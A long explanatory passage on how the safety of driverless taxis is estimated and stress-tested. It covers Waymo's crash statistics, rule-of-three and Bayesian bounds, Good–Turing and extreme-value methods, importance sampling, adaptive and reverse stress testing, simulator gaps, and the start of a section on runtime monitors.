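Ten years later, a fleet can cover the distance. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

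Those miles do not complete Kalra and Paddock's test because the record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers include crashes regardless of fault, though a developer could argue that the taxi did not cause this death. If it does count, the rule of three no longer applies. The chance of at most one event is e^(−λn)(1 + λn), which is 5 per cent when λn is 4.74. The bound after 271.3 million miles is therefore about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to bring it down to 1.09.

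Strictly, a developer who planned a test that allows no deaths may not extend it after one occurs. Betschinske and colleagues explain that each extension gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass by luck. Software changes are another difficulty, because even small ones can alter how a system behaves. Waymo assesses each software release separately, and its total mileage combines many versions.

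The human benchmark is also uncertain. The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. In 2015 there were 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so this correction adds about 9 per cent to the required distance. Waymo makes a correction in the opposite direction, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and human drivers are therefore in crashes more often than a count of crashes per mile suggests. Waymo also advises against using national averages, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

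The evidence is much stronger for less severe harm. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or roughly 3 crashes when about 58 would be expected. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo compiled these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes in an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not have to disclose their mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Even Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes.

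### Why finding and fixing failures can be so slow

These rates are averages over every kind of event. Developers try to lower them by driving, finding failures and fixing each one. This works well if a few kinds of event cause most of the failures. Koopman argues that driving instead has a heavy tail, with a huge number of event types that are each unlikely but together cause too much risk to ignore. He compares the problem to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a sample of a million tickets, which would probably not include a jackpot, the payout that matters most.

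Suppose a taxi fleet handles 10,000 types of event badly, and each type occurs once in a billion miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles, so the fleet should meet about 1,000 such events in 100 million miles. For any one type, the expected number is 0.1, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. The fleet should therefore have met about 952 of the 10,000 types. If engineers fix all 952 perfectly, the other 9,048 remain, and the rate falls only from one event per 100,000 miles to one per 110,500.

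A second fleet might have the same overall rate but only ten types of event, each occurring once in a million miles. The two fleets would look equally safe at the start.

| After 100 million miles | 10,000 rare types | 10 commoner types |
|---|---|---|
| Events met | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen | About 952 | 10 |
| Types seen exactly once | About 905 | Almost certainly none |
| Fall in the rate if engineers fix every type seen | 9.5 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |

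The first fleet would have to drive almost 700 million miles to halve its rate in this way, and 2.3 billion to cut it by 90 per cent. These figures assume that every fix works. If only half did, the first 100 million miles would lower the rate by less than 5 per cent. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo train its taxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that failures are harder to correct in "end-to-end" systems, in which one large model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions.

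The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a fix for one type may also help with similar ones. A taxi that learns to wait for a fallen tree may also wait for a fallen lamp post. Real fleets also probably face a mixture of common and rare types. Engineers would fix the common ones first, so progress would be fast at first and then slow down, and a developer who extrapolated from the early progress would overestimate later progress.

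### Estimating how much remains unseen

Engineers can estimate how often a fleet will meet types of event it has not met before, even though nobody can count those types. The method, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

Take any type of event, with a rate of r per mile. The chance that the fleet has not met it in n miles is e^(−rn), so on average it contributes r·e^(−rn) to the rate of events from unseen types. The chance that the fleet has met it exactly once is rn·e^(−rn), which is n times as large. The same is true of every type, however common or rare, and therefore of all of them added together. Engineers can thus estimate the rate of events from unseen types as the number of types seen once, divided by n. The overall rate is the number of all events divided by n. Dividing the first rate by the second gives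 the Good–Turing estimate:

share of future events from unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

In 1,000 events, the fleet with 10,000 rare types would have encountered about 905 of them exactly once, so the estimate is 0.905. This is correct, since 9,048 of the 10,000 equally common types remain unseen. For the other fleet, the estimate would be close to zero. Engineers could therefore tell the two fleets apart without knowing how many types existed.

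The estimate depends on how analysts classify events. If they file every incident under its exact street, weather and time of day, every type will have occurred once, and the estimate will be 1. If they use a single category called "obstruction", it will be close to zero. They should therefore choose the categories before they look at the data, and group events that the same fix would resolve. The log must also be complete. If a taxi misclassifies a hazard and drives past without harm, no one may record the event. The estimate covers only how often unseen events will occur, not how much harm they will do.

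Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method, by Hauer and others, for calculating the chance that a scenario type of a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving data. They add that collecting more data will not always complete the set. For example, if a fleet parks whenever it snows, more driving will not provide data on how its taxis behave in snow.

### Predicting collisions from near misses

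A fleet with no collisions may still have had many near misses. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, lets engineers estimate the risk of a collision from these near misses. They choose a measure of closeness, such as the smallest gap between a taxi and a cyclist it passes, and keep only the passes closer than some threshold, say one metre. Then they fit a curve to these gaps and extend it to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

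For a wide range of distributions, mathematicians have shown that values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If y is how far a near miss goes past the threshold, then

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, extreme values become rarer only slowly, and when it is negative, no value can exceed a certain limit.

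Small differences in ξ can greatly change the estimated collision rate. Suppose taxis pass within a metre of a cyclist 100 times in 100,000 miles, and the fitted σ is 10 centimetres. A collision requires an excess of one metre. If ξ is zero, the chance that a near miss is a collision is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, which means one collision in 22 million miles. If ξ is 0.1, the chance is 1 in 1,024, or one collision in about a million miles. If ξ is −0.1, collisions are impossible. With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish between these estimates.

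Åsljung and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, used the method on measurements from ordinary driving to predict collision rates. Their results were consistent with traffic statistics and required far less driving than a rule-of-three test. But the accuracy depended heavily on their measure of closeness and on other choices in the analysis. Betschinske and colleagues call the approach very promising but found no agreed criteria for choosing the measure. Engineers also have to show that the mathematical conditions hold for each system. Schrimpf, one of the review's two lead authors, had already proposed a version for emergency braking, so he has some stake in the method's success.

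Extrapolating from near misses can only predict collisions that arise in the same way as those near misses. A taxi that usually leaves cyclists too little room will make many close passes before it hits someone, but a taxi that mistakes a reflected green light for a real signal may drive into a junction at full speed with no near misses beforehand.

### Splitting a rare event into a trigger and a response

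When engineers already know what could trigger a failure, they can estimate two commoner things and multiply them. ISO 21448 includes this approach, which Betschinske and colleagues write as

rate of failures = rate of the trigger × chance of failure when the trigger occurs

Suppose a city's records show that a taxi will meet a dark junction at most once in 50,000 miles, and the developer wants fewer than one dangerous crossing in 100 million miles. The taxi can then fail at no more than one dark junction in 2,000. If the developer is 97.5 per cent confident in each of these two limits, the combined confidence is at least 95 per cent, because the two chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the rule of three becomes a rule of 3.7, so about 7,400 test crossings without a failure would be enough, whereas direct testing would take 300 million miles.

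The test crossings have to resemble real ones, including human drivers who arrive from other directions and don't know whose turn it is. The chance of failure also applies to only one version of the taxi, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to adjust it for another. Most importantly, the approach covers only triggers that somebody has already thought of. It therefore fits well with the search methods used to write an envelope, but the Good–Turing estimate is still needed to cover what those methods missed.

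Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including these two. A third, importance sampling, tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, but they found no one who had used it to shorten a road test. All ten had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective. A subsidiary of Continental, a car-parts maker, funded the research.

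### Starting from a belief about the system

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian statisticians include this knowledge in a prior distribution, which assigns a degree of belief to each possible rate, and update it as the fleet drives. The choice of prior can change the answer considerably. A flat prior, which gives all rates equal weight, produces the same 3/n bound. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice that puts more weight near zero, gives about 1.9/n and would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 176 million without making the taxis any safer. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

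Zhao, Strigini and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Most engineers could not justify a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "we are 50 per cent confident that the rate is at most ε". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

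The worst case is easy to work out for a fleet with no events. Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that they want to rule out. Within the favourable part of the prior, a clean record is least likely if the rate is exactly ε, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. Among the unacceptable rates, a clean record is most likely if the rate is barely above p, so the rest of the belief goes there. Bayes' theorem then gives

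confidence that the rate is at most p ≥ θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose p is the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of that. Engineers who begin 90 per cent confident that an autonomous vehicle's death rate is no higher than ε need 76 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that it is no higher than p. Those who begin 50 per cent confident need 300 million miles, slightly more than the rule of three requires, and those who begin 10 per cent confident need 524 million.

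If the engineers try to confirm ε itself, p equals ε, the exponential terms in the formula cancel, and their confidence stays at θ however far the fleet drives. In the worst case, a clean record can support a weaker claim but cannot strengthen their initial belief.

The result therefore depends on whether θ is credible. In established engineering, a disciplined design process gives grounds for confidence before testing begins. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that such confidence is much harder to justify for automated driving. They attribute this partly to machine learning and partly to the open world, which would make any driving system hard to assure.

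### When future miles differ from past ones

All these methods assume that future miles will resemble those already driven, apart from differences the engineers have explicitly corrected for. A contextual shock violates that assumption. The usual calculations also treat events as independent.

Suppose a taxi fleet drives 50 million miles a year in one city for five years without a serious collision. The rule of three gives a bound of one collision in 83 million miles. In that time, the city has one six-hour blackout. If the taxis keep driving at their usual rate, they cover only about 34,000 miles during it. The bound for driving in a blackout is one collision in about 11,000 miles, more than 7,000 times weaker. The overall figure remains correct as long as blackouts stay equally rare, but it no longer describes the risk if an ageing power grid begins to fail every month.

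A lasting change has a similar effect. Once electric bikes have raised the usual speed of cyclists, miles driven before the change are weaker evidence about today's streets. Betschinske and colleagues point out that old driving data may be less relevant to a new system because traffic changes.

A common-cause shock violates the second assumption. Suppose a blackout occurs on average once in ten years and causes 30 collisions across a fleet that has no other collisions. The long-run average is three collisions a year. If collisions were independent, a fleet with that average would have only a 5 per cent chance of a year without one, so a collision-free year would suggest a lower average. But because all the collisions happen during rare blackouts, about 90 per cent of years are collision-free, and an unsafe fleet would usually pass the test. Even if the fleet drives millions of miles in those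 years, the useful sample size for estimating this risk is the number of blackouts.

### Whether regulators should rely on these numbers

Supporters of such estimates can point out that someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria for that risk, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual justifications for these criteria, such as that the system causes no more harm than what it replaces, all need a quantity to compare. Without a number, a regulator would have to trust the developer's judgement. An estimate made before release can also be checked during the monitoring that ISO 21448 requires afterwards.

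Others object that a precise figure encourages confidence about events it barely covers. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if it harms nobody, yet a count of injuries leaves it out. Nolte and colleagues hold that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it. They want developers to document their assumptions, check them throughout the system's life, and ground the fleet in severe cases. Kalra and Paddock also expected uncertainty to persist, and called for regulations that could adapt as the technology developed. Waymo decides whether a system is safe enough before release, through a safety case, and uses its crash statistics only as a later check.

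The two positions are compatible if regulators treat high and low crash rates differently. A high rate is enough reason to refuse approval, but a low one supports approval only for the conditions in which it was recorded. A developer that wants permission for its taxis to cross dark junctions should therefore report how many they have crossed, rather than the total distance they have driven.

Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so its favourable comparison with human drivers applies only to other streets. In May 2026 the company paused freeway service in several cities to correct how its taxis behaved around construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents involving freeway construction in Phoenix. In November, California suspended the company's driverless freeway operations after repeated incursions into restricted areas, including a construction zone, according to SlashGear's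 *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

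## Stress-testing with rare and extreme scenarios

Blackouts, floods and evacuations are rare, so ordinary driving provides little evidence about them. In a stress test, engineers create such conditions, usually in a simulator, where they can repeat a dangerous event thousands of times without hurting anyone.

A driving simulator connects the taxi's software to a model of its surroundings. At each time step, the simulator draws the actions of other road users from probability distributions, the software responds, and the simulator calculates where everything moves. If the distributions match real traffic, the share of simulated trips that end in a crash is an estimate of the real crash rate.

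In plain random simulation, crashes are as rare as they are on the road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed as roughly 1/(pε²), where p is the probability of the event and ε is the relative error the tester will accept. For an event that happens on one trip in 100,000, a 10 per cent error requires about 10 million simulated trips.

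### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and give each crash less weight to make up for it. If P(x) is the natural probability of a run x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, then

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that end in a crash

where n counts all the runs, including those without a crash.

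Suppose one human driver in 1,000 goes straight through a dark junction without slowing, and the taxi collides with one in five of these reckless drivers and with nobody else, so the true rate is one collision in 5,000 crossings. In 10,000 ordinary runs, engineers would expect two collisions but could easily see none or four. If they instead make half of the simulated drivers reckless, the taxi should collide about 1,000 times. They then weight each collision by the natural probability of a reckless driver divided by the altered one, which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The 1,000 collisions therefore count as two in 10,000 runs, which matches the true rate. The estimate's typical error falls from about 70 per cent to about 3 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to be as accurate.

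Importance sampling helps much less with dangers that engineers don't suspect. Suppose an unknown flaw also makes the taxi hit one careful driver in 10,000, which raises the true rate to about three collisions in 10,000 crossings. Only 5,000 of the altered runs contain a careful driver, so there is a 61 per cent chance that the flaw causes no collisions in the study. The engineers would then report two collisions in 10,000, with a small margin of error. The method gives the right answer when averaged over many studies, but a single study can miss a third of the risk.

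Other drivers make many decisions during a trip, and the trip's weight is the product of P/q for all of them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose which decisions to alter. At each moment, the simulator lists the manoeuvres open to every nearby vehicle. It multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. The simulator makes the challenger's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while all the other vehicles drive normally.

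The simulator estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead of the system under test, because the testers treat that system as a black box. This is a weakness because a manoeuvre that people handle easily might confuse the software. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing some natural behaviour into the challenger's.

### Learning which conditions cause crashes

Engineers may not know in advance which conditions to make more common in simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search for them. They ran a batch of simulations with normal traffic, picked out the most dangerous 1 per cent, shifted the traffic settings towards those runs, and repeated the process with the new settings. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision at any point in a run.

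One study simulated a car driving two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles, which were controlled by neural networks trained on videos of highway traffic. Its method learned simulation settings that made dangerous events more common, producing 2 to 20 times as many as plain simulation. In a test of a camera-based driving system, 50,000 runs with these settings gave an estimated probability of 5.9 in 100,000 for one kind of event, with a standard error of 1.8. The same number of plain runs gave an estimate of 11.3 in 100,000, with a standard error of 4.6. Learning the settings took another 20,000 runs.

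In the altered traffic, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. Sideswipes were also common, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A vehicle alongside is closer to the centre than one in front, so sideswipes counted as more dangerous. The choice of measure therefore affects what a search finds, and a developer who measures only collisions will not discover that a taxi blocks fire engines.

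Uneventful driving also slows training, because simulated drivers learn nothing useful from it. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published dense reinforcement learning, a method that removes it from the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing vehicles, the team cut the long periods in which everybody behaved as expected and trained the background vehicles only on moments that demanded action, such as a driver running a red light. They then tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on highway and urban tracks, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

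This speed-up is far larger than the one O'Kelly and colleagues reported, but the two are not directly comparable. The rarer an event is, the more time a tester can save by making it common in the test. A faster test depends on an accurate model of traffic just as much as a slower one does.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A program acts as the system's opponent and chooses what happens around the system at each step. Its score for each step is the logarithm of the probability of what it chose, so less likely events score lower. The program receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise loses more points the further the system was from failing. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with the most likely events it can.

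Suppose a taxi crashes if the car ahead brakes hard and a pedestrian steps out at the same time, and these events are independent, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its score, the natural logarithm of that probability, is −9.2. A crash that requires a one-in-a-million manoeuvre by a lorry scores −13.8. The program would therefore choose the first crash, because it is more likely.

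The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision about 20 to 40 seconds ahead and tells them to climb or descend. The researchers counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The program found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then tried to cause failures, so these figures are not failure rates.

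In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the instruction to climb, so he climbed towards the other plane from below. In another, three aircraft received conflicting messages because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and it told all three to keep the same vertical speed. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults, but doesn't show that it finds unknown ones.

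Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the program found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed. A search with the roles reversed found 39 in which only TCAS failed. A taxi developer could run the same comparison before every software update to look for crashes that the old version would have avoided.

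Moss, Lee and colleagues later applied this method to commercial flight software still in development (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020). The method found more failures than the baseline methods did, and those failures were more likely to occur.

Favoring likely failures can be a drawback when testing for extreme events. If engineers set the probability of a citywide power cut too low, the program will avoid scenarios that include one, and a known danger will be neglected just as it is when analysts dismiss it as negligible.

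### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

In reverse stress testing, which also begins with failure, a bank assumes it has collapsed and asks what could have caused the collapse. In an ordinary stress test, the bank starts with a possible cause, such as a 20 per cent fall in house prices, and estimates its losses. The reverse test lets analysts describe a cause before they agree on how likely it is, so they cannot dismiss it as negligible at the outset.

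A taxi developer can use the method to check a rainfall limit. The unacceptable outcome might be that a taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour detects a pedestrian too late to stop. The stopping distance is vt + v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, t is the reaction time, μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a μ of 0.4 on a wet road, the taxi needs 31.5 metres to stop.

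Track tests might show that a vehicle detects a pedestrian at 45 metres in rain of 5 millimetres an hour and at 32 metres in rain of 10 millimetres an hour. A developer who varied only the rain would set the limit at 10 millimetres an hour. In a reverse test, the developer asks what else could make the detection distance shorter than the stopping distance. The answers might include dirty sensors, which reduce the detection distance by a fifth, and a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, which lengthens the stopping distance.

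| Conditions in 5 millimetres of rain an hour | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Stops in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensors, ordinary wet road | 45 m | 31.5 m | Yes |
| Dirty sensors, ordinary wet road | 36 m | 31.5 m | Yes |
| Clean sensors, slippery road | 45 m | 39.7 m | Yes |
| Dirty sensors, slippery road | 36 m | 39.7 m | No |

The taxi can therefore fail at half the proposed limit. The developer could lower the limit, monitor the sensors for dirt, or slow the taxi in rain. At 30 kilometres an hour, the taxi needs only 16 metres to stop on the slippery road.

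The share of traffic signals out of service works the same way. Suppose a taxi gets stuck at one dark junction in 20, a typical trip crosses 20 junctions with signals, and the city will accept no more than one trip in 20 getting stuck. If the outages are spread evenly, the fleet reaches this limit when about 5 per cent of all signals are out. A long wait for remote assistance could justify a lower limit. The developer could then write the figure into the ODD, for example as the point at which taxis stop accepting passengers.

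Developers should also simulate conditions beyond the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), because an autonomous taxi that crosses one has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. ISO 21448 supports this because, as Betschinske and colleagues note, it does not restrict hazard analysis to the ODD.

### A test of an open-source driving system

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results of two tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity's track. The operational design domain (ODD) was urban driving in daylight, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

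One test resembles a driving examination and covers 14 skills, such as reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. To set the difficulty, the team took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and calculated how hard the vehicle behind would have to brake to avoid a collision. They chose cases of low, medium and high risk, leaving out those in which a crash was unavoidable. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

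Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It stopped at every red light and for every pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79 per cent of cases.

In the other test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among simulated traffic, with importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more frequent. The team estimated one crash every 332 miles, compared with one every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware is probably less capable than commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure can't be used to judge the safety of driverless taxis in general.

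The laps also exposed faults that the examination had not. In one roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze after another vehicle edged into its path, but only when the two were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware stopped on a green light and blocked the junction because its software for predicting other vehicles' movements ignored traffic signals and predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going.

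Such faults arose in good weather with the signals working. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that more than 90 per cent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue that testers should not concentrate only on rare events. Nearly all driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so the finding does not mean that a mile in a blackout is as safe as a normal one. But fixing a taxi that still hits pedestrians on a clear day is more urgent than simulating a hurricane.

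### Choosing what to test

Engineers also stress-test parts of a system on recorded data. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for choosing which recordings to examine, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A "slice" is a set of recordings that share a risky condition, such as low light. Engineers weight each slice by how severe and common the condition is, how hard it is to detect, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. They then add up the weights of the slices each recording belongs to, and examine the recordings with the highest totals first.

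Hüger, who works at the car software company CARIAD, tried this in August 2026 on 1,000 images from a car's front camera. A language model suggested risky conditions, and he kept six that simple software could recognise. He then compared three ways of choosing 200 images to test a small pedestrian detector. An image counted as a critical failure if it showed at least one of the six conditions and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0 per cent of the images chosen at random, 35.0 per cent of those chosen by a rule of thumb, and 98.5 per cent of those chosen by the risk ranking.

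The definition explains most of this increase. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so they could not count as critical failures even if the detector missed every pedestrian in them. A typical random sample could therefore score at most about 37 per cent, and 34.0 per cent is close to that maximum. The detector missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random sample (95.5 per cent) than in the risk-ranked one (87.3 per cent). The experiment shows that the ranking put more images from the chosen slices into the sample and the detector failed in nearly all of them.

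The slices also contained few extreme conditions. The 1,000 images included only two in low light and three with glare, and none of those with glare made the final selection. Hüger's protocol requires a developer to report such gaps alongside the results, and this disclosure may be more useful than the ranking. A regulator who read the report would know that the test provided almost no evidence about driving at night.

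A sample of risky images cannot show how often a detector fails in normal use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the real ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

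In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed adding probabilities to the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers state how often conditions such as snow or darkness occur and how conditions depend on one another, for example that it is usually warmer in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. Engineers can use the model to draw a representative set of tests, decide how many they need, or correct the results of a test that used the wrong mixture of conditions. Wiesbrock demonstrates how to build such a model for driverless trains.

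Such a model would also let engineers recalculate a taxi's risk when conditions in the city change. Suppose a taxi fails at 0.1 per cent of junctions with working signals and 5 per cent of those with dark signals. If one signal in 10,000 is dark, the overall failure rate is still about 0.1 per cent. If a power cut darkens 20 per cent of the signals, the rate rises to 1.08 per cent. The developer needs accurate failure rates for both kinds of junction, so a stress test at dark junctions complements a representative model of the city.

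### What a simulator leaves out

The main objection to simulation is that a simulator contains only what its makers thought to model. In the ACAS X experiments, for instance, sensors worked perfectly and pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues say that some of the failures they found are therefore rarer in reality than their model predicts. Omissions can also make a system look safer than it is, as leaving out sensor errors probably did.

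Liu and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They gave Autoware the true position of every object instead of making it interpret images, so their estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as those from low sun or a dirty camera. They name realistic sensor data and human behaviour as the two largest gaps between simulation and the road.

Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the team had adjusted how often the simulated drivers overlooked other vehicles until the crashes matched real statistics. Even a perfect match for normal traffic would not show how people behave when the signals fail.

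**Generative world models** might fill some of these gaps. These are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next in a scene, and some can produce the images a camera would capture. A developer could use one to generate a flooded street without programming each wave and reflection. Liu and colleagues mention Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos as tools that could provide realistic sensor data. They see potential in world models but call for more research before anyone relies on them for testing.

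To validate the model, a developer would have to show that a taxi behaves in a generated flood as it would in a real one, not just that the video looks convincing. One way is to keep recordings of a real flood out of the training data, generate the same street and water level, and compare where the taxi detects the water and when it brakes in each version. This is difficult for the most extreme events, which have few recordings or none. A model trained without footage of floating cars may show the taxi driving through water that would carry it away.

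Field data can reveal what a simulator's makers left out. For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests, according to Betschinske and colleagues. Developers can then turn each surprise on the road into a new simulation, with variations in speed, light and traffic, but they have to wait for the surprise to happen first.

**Track tests** put the real vehicle, with its brakes and sensors, into situations that the developer chooses. At Mcity, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software against robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. The car passed all ten cases. Ten is a small sample, since a system that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten randomly chosen cases.

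The team also put Autoware in a real Lincoln and had it react to simulated traffic as it drove round the empty track. It crashed in several ways, much as it had in the simulator. In one case, a simulated car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. But the comparison does not validate the treatment of sensors, because the team again gave the software the true positions of the other vehicles.

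*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developers first test a system by flying planned encounters in controlled airspace to find faults, but do not treat these flights as proof that it meets its safety requirements. Once the system is more mature, ordinary airline pilots use it for a long period in unscripted encounters. A driverless-taxi company could follow the same order, provided its early trips stayed within a narrow operating envelope.

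Drills with emergency services could test human behaviour that is difficult to program. The city might switch off the signals at a closed junction while firefighters lay hoses across the road and a police officer directs traffic by hand. Engineers would learn which gestures the officer uses and whether firefighters know how to move a stopped driverless taxi. But everyone in a drill expects the taxi, and a real emergency is likely to be more confused.

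### What a passed stress test supports

When importance sampling gives a low crash rate, a developer may claim that the tested version of the software is unlikely to exceed that rate in the tested conditions, provided the simulator represents them accurately. O'Kelly and colleagues say that this probability is meaningful only if engineers can estimate normal traffic well, but that the search can find dangerous scenarios even with a poor traffic model. A failure found in simulation is therefore worth investigating even when engineers don't trust the estimated rate.

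Adaptive stress testing supports a weaker claim when it finds no failure than when it finds one. Lee and colleagues point out that the failure may not exist, or the program may not have found it. A developer can check the search by planting faults in the software. A clean result means more if the search has found 18 of 20 planted faults than if it has found three. Because the developer has to imagine the faults, this check cannot show how well the search would find faults of a completely different kind.

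In the driving examination, Liu and colleagues test a set of chosen cases and assume that a system that passes one will also pass similar ones. They calculate their confidence from how much of the range the chosen cases cover. The roundabout fault suggests that this assumption can fail. It appeared only in one particular arrangement of the two vehicles, so a system could have such a fault and still pass the cases on either side of it.

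The claim also has to state the conditions it covers. Suppose a taxi crosses dark junctions safely in a million simulated runs and 200 varied track tests. By the rule of three, the track tests alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent per crossing, so most of the support for a lower figure must come from the simulator. A regulator might accept this as grounds to let taxis cross dark junctions slowly in daylight while the company collects data from real ones. If every test was on a dry road, the regulator would still have no evidence of how the taxis handle a power cut during a flood.

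## Detecting that conditions have left the envelope, and what the system does next

A taxi with permission to cross dark junctions on dry roads has to detect for itself, often within seconds, that the road is no longer dry, and then respond safely. Detection has received more attention than the response. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Handling change during operation*, an index of safety guidance from the University of York, marks guidance as available on monitoring a robot at work but not on defining a safe response to a change.

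### Three kinds of detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by what they examine. Some compare the surroundings with the written limits of the ODD, some compare incoming data with the model's training data, and others look for signs that the model is making a mistake.

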